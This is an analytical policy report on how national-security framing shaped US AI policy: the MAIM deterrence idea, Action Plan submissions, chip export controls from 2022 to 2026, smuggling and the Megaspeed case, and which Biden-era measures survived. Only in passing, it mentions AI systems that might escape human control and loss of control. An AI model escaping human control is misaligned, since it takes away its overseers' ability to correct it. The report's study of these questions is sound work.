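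*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued against such a project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the effort, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it could deter reckless projects. Their strategy also included keeping chips and model weights away from rogue actors and building up domestic chip production.

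One important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that progress inside a data centre, unlike a missile launch, is neither visible nor clear in its meaning. A government would have to guess how far its rival had got, and a wrong guess in either direction could be disastrous. Still, the two texts show that the security framing can support opposing conclusions. Aschenbrenner used it to argue for a national sprint, while Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that a sprint would invite attack.

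### Submissions to the AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Anthropic asked for federal agencies to build the capacity to test both American and foreign models for security risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with the government on national security risks in return for relief from state AI laws. Amazon used national security to argue for open markets. The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control.

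The administration took up the testing request in its July 2025 plan, which directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It did not adopt the moratorium. This fits the view that the security framing helped modest proposals and did little for radical ones, but a deregulatory White House would probably have rejected a moratorium however it was framed. The testing body also already existed, and the Commerce Department had renamed it a month before the plan. Anthropic was therefore asking the government to continue existing work, which is easier to win support for than a new programme.

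### What message tests can show

A randomised message test could separate the effect of the security framing from the effect of the people who presented it. In a hypothetical test, 2,000 people read the same proposal for testing AI models. Half of them, chosen at random, also read a paragraph about terrorists and bioweapons, and the other half read one about fraud. If 60 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second support the proposal, the security frame produces five percentage points more support than the fraud frame, though it might have no advantage over a paragraph about children.

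Direct comparisons of this kind are scarce for frontier AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between regulatory packages with varying features. The experiment did not test arguments for the policies. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI. This fits poorly with some advocates' assumption that talk of military danger makes people want their own country to act alone.

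Polls also suggest that a security message has limited room to raise public support. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that most of the American public already favoured regulation. There is less evidence about officials' views. The same paper compares surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, and it identified only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed AI policy messages to US state legislators in a field experiment, but they measured whether the legislators engaged with the messages, not whether they voted for a bill.

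Tests on the public cannot fill this gap. A respondent reads one paragraph and answers with nothing at stake, while a senator hears from companies, party leaders and agencies for months and may lose support at the next election because of a vote. An average across the public is also weak evidence about the few dozen people who draft an executive order. Such tests would also miss the enabling role that O'Mahoney describes, in which an argument helps a rule to pass without persuading anyone.

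## Chip export controls before 2023

On 7 October 2022, the US government announced that no one in any country could sell the most powerful AI chips to China without an American licence, and that it would refuse most applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later. The rule looks like an early success for the security framing, because it directly limits who can build frontier AI and officials defended it mainly on security grounds, but it's less clear how much people worried about AI risk had to do with it.

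### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list of controlled items, and a company must apply for a licence to send one to a restricted destination. The bureau reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which amounts to a ban.

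The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, universities and institutes that officials have specific reasons to consider a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need extra licences to supply them. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the text of the October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

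The foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on American equipment. Without the rule, American export law would have little power over a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, point out that every chip factory uses at least some American machines. The rule can therefore cover every advanced GPU in the world, the type of processor on which developers train most AI models. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of machines.

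Performance thresholds determine which chips need a licence. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* simplifies the 2022 rule as covering chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip that performed 500 trillion operations per second but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second was not covered. The second condition excluded chips for video game consoles while still covering those that developers link together in data centres to train large models.

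### From single companies to a whole country

The US government first tried to keep chips from particular users. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and CSIS reports that the university used them to build world-leading supercomputers.

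In April 2018, the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July in return for a new fine and outside monitoring, but the ban had shown how much a large Chinese company depended on American parts.

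The administration next targeted Huawei, a bigger Chinese telecoms company. In *The Missing Chips*, Bown (2021) writes that the legal case against Huawei formally had little to do with national security, although he has no doubt that security worries motivated the prosecutors. The administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make chips for it. In 2020, officials used the foreign direct product rule to stop this, and Huawei's chip design business was out of the market for several years.

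Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, described the next step to Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 podcast. He said Biden's officials adapted the method the Trump administration had used to deny Huawei all chips, so that it would deny certain chips to all of China.

Congress had meanwhile passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directed the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies. The department then sought public comment on controlling AI itself, but this had little effect at first. In January 2020, the department announced a licence requirement for some AI software that analyses satellite images, which Bown (2020) describes as the first of its kind. The bureau issued the 2022 rule under the act but avoided the act's special procedure for emerging technologies, which requires a public comment period.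 It said the need to restrict chipmaking machines was too urgent to wait for comments.

The United States also tried to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, which prints the patterns on the most advanced chips. American officials lobbied the Dutch government to keep this equipment out of China, and the government decided not to renew ASML's export licence. From the start of Biden's presidency, his officials also held talks with the Netherlands and Japan, hoping to restrict less advanced machines too, but they had reached no agreement by October 2022.

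The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, had also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. The lawyer Abdelhady notes that it wanted the United States to impose some of these controls alone and others with allies. The commission's final report, in March 2021, set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking on 16 September 2022 to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan also praised the technology restrictions on Russia. He said they had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers, which he took as proof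 that export controls could weaken an opponent as well as prevent sales.

The speech explained a policy that was already under way. Two weeks earlier, the public had learned that the Commerce Department had sent letters to the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD, restricting sales of their best AI chips to China. The October rule extended the restriction beyond those two companies. It also covered machines for making advanced chips, parts for Chinese companies that wanted to build such machines, and American citizens who helped run advanced chip factories in China.

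### The government's reasons

The bureau gave three main reasons for the rule. China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, for example by making military planning faster and autonomous systems more capable. It was also using supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Finally, it was using AI to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights.

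The bureau did not mention AI accidents, misalignment or loss of control, and neither did Sullivan in his speech. Even in the passage on autonomous military systems, the bureau was concerned that they would work well, not that they might malfunction.

This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the law required the bureau to justify the rule on national security and foreign policy grounds.

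McGuire's account is more useful because he had no statute to satisfy. He said officials had a theory that AI models would keep improving rapidly as developers trained them with more computing power. Mallaby noted that few people outside the AI companies accepted this in 2022. When Mallaby asked how officials had ranked the risks, McGuire talked about better battlefield decisions, an advantage in cyber operations and the economic benefits of being in the lead. All of these concern the risk of falling behind a rival. McGuire was recalling events from several years earlier and defending a policy he had worked on, but safety concerns were common by the time he spoke in 2026, so he had no obvious reason to hide one.

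The design of the rule supports the same conclusion. The companies building frontier AI were mostly American, and the rule did not require them to test or restrain anything. This is not conclusive, because someone who thought, as Aschenbrenner later did, that a long American lead would leave time for caution could have supported exactly this rule out of fear of losing control of AI. Chinese companies could also still rent the controlled chips in data centres outside China, in most cases without breaking the rule, but this gap weakens the military case for the rule as well, so it is weak evidence of motive.

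### The researchers who came early

Researchers concerned about AI risk had been working on export controls for years. CSET, whose main donor also funded work on AI risk, wrote to the Commerce Department on 10 January 2019, the month of its founding grant. It told the department that it already had a project on AI exports and warned that it would be dangerous for democracies to lose their lead (CSET, 2019). That August, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, who studied the governance of advanced AI, published *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019) on a website popular with security officials.

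The most detailed early proposal was *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020). It focused on the machines used to make chips, which account for as much as 80 percent of the cost of a chip factory. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90 percent of the market for these machines, and China made about 2 percent. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries stopped supplying the machines to China, its share of world chip capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when adjusted for chip quality. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, and democracies could refuse to supply them to its army and police.

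Khan and Flynn wanted other Chinese buyers to keep getting chips, because a general ban would encourage China to make its own. The 2022 rule followed their advice on chipmaking machines much more closely than their advice on chips.

| | Khan and Flynn, 2020 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Presume denial | Presume denial in most cases |
| Role of allies | Act with Japan and the Netherlands | Act alone and keep negotiating |
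| Chips for China's military | Refuse | Refuse |
| Advanced AI chips for Chinese civilian companies | Allow | Presume denial |

Other CSET work resembles the October rule more closely. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* lists machines and chip design software among the "chokepoints" where China depended on the United States and its allies. CSIS later described the rule as a set of chokeholds on chips, design software, machines and the parts inside the machines. In the policy brief accompanying its paper, CSET also gave a rare hint of a safety motive, writing that control over chip production would help democracies ensure that technologies are developed and used "safely and ethically". It did not connect this with accidents or loss of control.

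Some of the researchers then went into government. Saif Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021, a month after Matheny moved to the White House. In March, Khan had co-authored *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the government's tools for shaping AI, written at an Oxford institute known for its work on risks to humanity's survival. Matheny, Carrick Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy commented on the report.

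### Would the controls have come anyway?

Tighter controls of some kind were very likely. The ZTE ban, the 2018 act and the first attempts to keep chips from the Chinese military all came before CSET existed. The administration that imposed the Huawei measures was already in conflict with China over trade and 5G networks. In October 2020, *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) sorted the debate over chipmaking machines into three camps: no restrictions, a balance between trade and security, and a full separation of the two countries' technology. Other think tanks had also joined the debate. In the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) called for a new approach to technology exports, with chips as its main example.

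The rule's scope is harder to explain by the continuation of earlier policy alone, which might have meant adding more Chinese companies to the Entity List. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls the rule the most expansive export control action in decades. Some experts did not want to go further, and CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* had warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China.

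The government's experience can explain much of the difference. The Xeon episode had shown that selling to civilians while refusing the military did not work, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurred the line between the two. CSIS gives this as the reason for the general ban on advanced AI chips. It explains the ban better than Khan and Flynn's paper does, since the paper recommended the opposite for civilian buyers. Khan may have changed his mind after he joined the government.

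The researchers' influence is more plausible in the details of the controls. A threshold based partly on how fast chips communicate fits the view that AI progress depends on huge clusters of chips, which people worried about AI risk took seriously early on. But the bureau also had technical experts, and the United States had long used performance thresholds for supercomputers. McGuire added that officials disagreed about how likely AI was to keep improving with more computing power, and supported the controls because they expected them to be worthwhile either way. If so, the controls may not have depended on the belief that it would.

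The public record contains no direct evidence of influence, such as a draft that changed after Khan or Matheny commented on it. It does show that people with relevant proposals held relevant jobs while the administration was writing the rule. That makes it more likely than not that they had some influence on its design and timing. It is much less likely that the United States would have left chip exports to China alone without them.

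Advocates who began campaigning in 2023 cannot have caused the 2022 rule. That rule also made later controls of the same kind more likely, because the bureau now had a threshold to adjust, a legal method that worked and a public commitment to keep the largest possible lead. If a later update already had a 0.9 chance of happening, a campaign for it could have raised that chance by at most 0.1. A campaign could have made more difference to measures that depart from the 2022 approach, such as controls on renting chips through the cloud, which were less likely to happen without one.

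## Chip export controls from 2023 to 2026

The October 2022 rule let Nvidia keep selling China any chip that exchanged data slowly enough. Nvidia soon adapted its best chip, the H100, into the H800, which had slower links to other chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

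### From the H800 to the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by dropping the test for data exchange. It now measured chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The main cutoff was 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). A second measure divided the score by the chip's area to stop buyers from evading the rule by combining many small, fast chips.

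The bureau also required licences for exports to about 40 countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated, to stop resale through third countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with a total processing performance under 2,400.

In December 2024, the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to an AI processor. Without enough of it, a Chinese company that can make processors can't turn them all into working AI chips. The bureau also restricted more kinds of chipmaking machines and added about 140 companies to the Entity List.

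The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups a country was in. About 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy at all. Most other countries each faced a cap of roughly 50,000 top chips through 2027, although data centres that met security conditions could get more. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

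In May 2025, just before the rule's main duties took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, although *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) dates the rescission to May 2025.

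### The H20 and the H200

The new administration was at first stricter about China. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. During trade talks in Geneva and London, officials insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion. But in July they promised to approve the licences, a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump.

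Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then admitted that the H20 had been part of the talks, in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth minerals. "You might say that that was a negotiating chip," he said (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). In August, Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales.

In December 2025, Trump made a much bigger concession by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a 25 percent cut. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 cutoff and nearly seven times the H20's score. A January 2026 rule moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Outside reviewers had to check the chips, and sales to China could not exceed a limit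 tied to U.S. sales.

The H200 was no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters still mainly used chips of the H200's generation in December 2025.

Licensing records show that the bureau approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the figures in November 2026.

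None of these chips had shipped by 11 May. Nvidia later said it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which suggests some shipped after that date. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military had bought H200s in October 2026, despite being on a US blacklist. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its planned conditions for the sales in early 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and its lawyer then presented the Chinese companies' views to US agencies. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result.

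### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

A Chinese developer could avoid export licensing by renting chips in another country. The Commerce Department addressed this on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the department will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The department also extended the general licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-linked companies, and tightened it for the United Arab Emirates.

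Southeast Asia mattered to the export controls partly because of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, which the company denies.

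The Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told lawmakers that Nvidia decided in October 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed. He added that he may not have told Nvidia's other customers in the region about the decision, and some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed.

The case became a political scandal on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had judged Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese asset and close to Jensen Huang. China calls the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang admitted an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). ABC News also reported the resignation and reinstatement.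 On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November, its first additions in more than a year. McGuire, who had worked on the controls under Biden, objected that the department had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would do almost nothing without it, because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* countered that the omission matters mainly for weaker chips, because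 a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

### The fight over the defence bill

Trump could reverse chip policy easily because Congress had left the decisions to the executive. Members of both parties tried to change this through the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The Senate's version, passed in October 2025, included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Congress dropped it from the final bill after the White House opposed it.

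A year later, the Senate's version of the next defence bill contained three proposals, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control over sales of advanced chips, modelled on its review of foreign arms sales. A November draft went further and would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require some chips to report their location. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

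Opponents also argued from the national interest. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expected chip buyers to avoid American products too. He also cited the chip industry's warning that the proposed security mechanisms were untested and might not work.

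The House had passed its defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version that month because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. By November, the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. That text was still unsettled on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. He put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent.

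### Did the controls slow China?

The controls probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have bought, and the licence applications are good evidence of this. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, implies that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. In the following months, chip companies applied for licences to sell China 3.4 million chips, most of them at least as fast as an H100. Applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts, but even half that number would have nearly doubled China's supply.

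Smuggling reduced the controls' effect. From indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimated the true number at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Still, smugglers charge more, and their customers can't count on steady supply or service.

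If every chip approved under the H200 policy had shipped, China would have gained at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 44 percent of its total at the end of 2025, and more than the median estimate of everything smuggled in before the policy.

Estimates of China's own production depend on whether they count chips or computing power. The former congressman noted that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* describes how local companies have gained on Nvidia, which once held about 90 percent of the Chinese market. But a Huawei chip has much less computing power than an Nvidia one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and names high-bandwidth memory as the main limit. With only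 Chinese-made memory, Huawei would stay around 1 percent through 2028. This suggests that the December 2024 rule restricted the right component, although a shortage of memory might have held Huawei back even without the rule.

The evidence that the controls limited China's access to chips is considerably better than the evidence that they held back its best models. Less computing power does not mean equally weaker models, and a Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the controls may even have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek, the usual example, is a poor test of strict controls because it used chips that the first rule had allowed. Its engineers would also have had reasons to save computing power without any controls.

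### Did they make frontier AI safer?

Even if the controls slowed China, they make frontier AI safer only if someone uses the delay well. Aschenbrenner's argument for a long lead depends on the controls lengthening the American lead and on American developers using part of it to proceed more cautiously.

There is some evidence for the first and very little for the second. None of the chip rules since 2022 made an American company delay a model. American companies also compete with each other, and a rule that holds back Alibaba does not stop OpenAI from overtaking Anthropic. A lead over China could help if the US government wanted to slow all its companies at once, since it would remove one objection, that China would overtake them. But the politicians who pushed hardest for the controls in 2026 wanted to keep America ahead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained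 that Nvidia had "endangered America's lead in the AI race".

A better safety argument is that control over chips gives governments leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the countries that make advanced chips should regulate their own AI developers and refuse to supply chips to states that don't. No country could then attract developers by offering lax rules. The Diffusion Rule came closest to this by tying access to security conditions in data centres around the world. Those conditions protected chips and weights from theft but did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous behaviour. The November 2026 rule applies based on who uses the computing power and where their parent company is, regardless of whether they use it safely.

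Such a regime would also need checks that barely exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the current controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale. Location reports under the Chip Security Act would be a first step. They would help catch smugglers and might later help enforce a treaty.

Critics reply that the controls intensify rivalry and so make safety agreements harder. China has often expressed its anger publicly. When the three bills entered the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, China's embassy told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China also used its rare-earth minerals as leverage in the 2025 talks, and the H20 was part of the bargain.

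It is harder to show that the controls prevented any agreement on safety. The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, after both the 2022 and 2023 rules. China had begun subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls did not create its wish for independence, though they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local chips. If these companies stop needing American suppliers, the United States will lose the leverage that the safety argument relies on.

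On balance, the controls have given the United States the option of being cautious, which it has not yet used. The harm to cooperation is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Neither side can credibly claim that the controls have so far made frontier AI much safer or much more dangerous.

### How much did safety advocates change?

Both sides of the H200 dispute used national security framing, so the framing explains little about the dispute. Mast argued for tighter limits on advanced chips going to China when he promoted the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. The activist Laura Loomer called his bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Supporters of the sales said strict licences could protect security without losing the market to Chinese suppliers. Khan and Flynn had similarly argued in 2020 that Chinese civilian buyers should remain dependent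 on foreign chips.

After leaving the National Security Council, Saif Khan helped write IFP's case against selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues warned that such sales would sharply reduce the American advantage in computing power. They estimated that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's best chips. The December decision covered the H200 but not Blackwell chips. This fits the view that such analysis helped keep Blackwell chips out of the decision, but Trump may also have wanted to hold back Blackwell sales for later bargaining.

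The tightening in 2023 and 2024 would very probably have happened without safety advocates. Nvidia had exposed the flaw in the first rule by designing a chip to get around it, and the bureau had publicly committed to keeping China behind. Advocates had more room to influence the Diffusion Rule, since existing policy did not require a worldwide system. Buchanan and other officials with ties to CSET had worked on chip policy in the Biden White House. Any influence they had on the rule had little lasting effect, because the next administration dropped it within four months.

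Advocates then lost the arguments over the H20 and H200, even though they framed their case in the administration's own national security terms. Trade talks and Huang's access to Trump explain these decisions better than that framing does.

The scandal contributed a great deal to the changes of late 2026, but less than their timing suggests. All three bills were on their way into the Senate's defence bill by July, more than three months before the New York Times story. The rule on rented chips came out 18 days after the story, which is very little time to write a rule that long, so officials had probably started earlier. The White House had already added language on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

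The Chip Security Act is the most plausible case of advocates' influence because location checks were a new kind of control, less likely than a change to a performance threshold to come from the bureau's routine work. CNAS published a report on preventing AI chip smuggling in October 2023, and members of the House introduced the bill in May 2025, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Congress therefore had a developed proposal when the scandal gave members a reason to act. This order of events makes influence possible but does not prove it, since members could support the bill to stop smuggling without worrying about loss of control over AI.

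## Which Biden-era AI measures survived 2025

President Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025 provides a rough test of whether the security framing protected AI measures. If it did, measures that the Biden administration had justified by national security should have outlasted those it had justified by civil rights, working conditions or good government. The test is rough because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as how easily a president could repeal them and how much they cost companies.

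### The orders of January 2025

Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered far more than security. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any known model had used by then. It also told the Labor Department to write principles for employers who use AI, and told agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order because they thought it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

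Trump kept the promise through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by his count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraph, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI. A security purpose did not always protect an order from being revoked, since the list also included the order that created a council on transnational organised crime.

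Trump's list of rescinded orders included one as recent as 16 January 2025, on government jobs for former AmeriCorps volunteers, but left out Biden's order on data centres, signed two days earlier, and his last order on cybersecurity. It also left out Biden's national security memoranda. Trump instead told his national security adviser to review all of them and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

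Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which commits the country to "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Three White House advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Parts of Biden's programme could therefore survive the revocation of the order that had created them. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

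The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan has no legal force of its own. It recommended testing frontier models for national security risks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's voluntary guide to AI risk. This selection is better evidence than the January repeal that the national security framing helped measures survive, because officials had six months to decide what to keep. But partisanship may have influenced their choices as much as security did, since Republicans had objected to diversity and climate programmes long before anyone applied them to AI.

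### Thirteen measures compared

The table covers the main Biden-era measures on AI, with those justified mainly by security first.

| Measure | Legal instrument | Main stated reason | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Executive Order 14110, under the Defense Production Act | Security | Ended January 2025 |
| Quarterly reports on models and computing clusters | Proposed Commerce Department rule under the same act | Security | Unfinished when the order behind it ended |
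| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed Commerce Department rule under emergency powers | Security | Still a proposal in March 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum on AI | Presidential memorandum | Security | In force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it |
| Government testing of frontier models | Commerce Department institute | Security and safety | Continues under new names |
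| Chip export controls of 2022 to 2024 | Regulations | Security | Continue, with looser rules for some sales to China |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | Security | No enforcement from May 2025, formal end in November 2026 |
| AI provisions of the last cybersecurity order | Executive Order 14144 | Security | Continue in amended form since June 2025 |
| Safeguards for AI in security agencies | Framework published with the 2024 memorandum | Rights and safety | Ended June 2026 |
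| Rules for federal use and purchase of AI | Budget office memoranda | Rights, safety and efficiency | Successor rules in force |
| Sites and power for data centres | Executive Order 14141 | Economic competitiveness | New order in July 2025, with federal support but fewer conditions |
| Civil rights provisions | Executive Order 14110 | Civil rights | Ended January 2025 |
| Worker provisions | Executive Order 14110 | Working conditions | Ended January 2025 |

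The dates in the last two rows are when the president's instructions ended. Guidance that agencies had already written under those instructions went into the review under Executive Order 14179, and an agency can stop applying guidance without announcing it.

Suppose we count a measure as surviving if the government was still doing roughly the same thing, whether under the original document or another. Four of the eight security measures then survived (the memorandum, the testing, the chip controls and the cybersecurity provisions), as did two of the other five measures (the budget office's rules and the support for data centres). The survival rates are 50 percent for security measures and 40 percent for the others, which looks like a small advantage for security.

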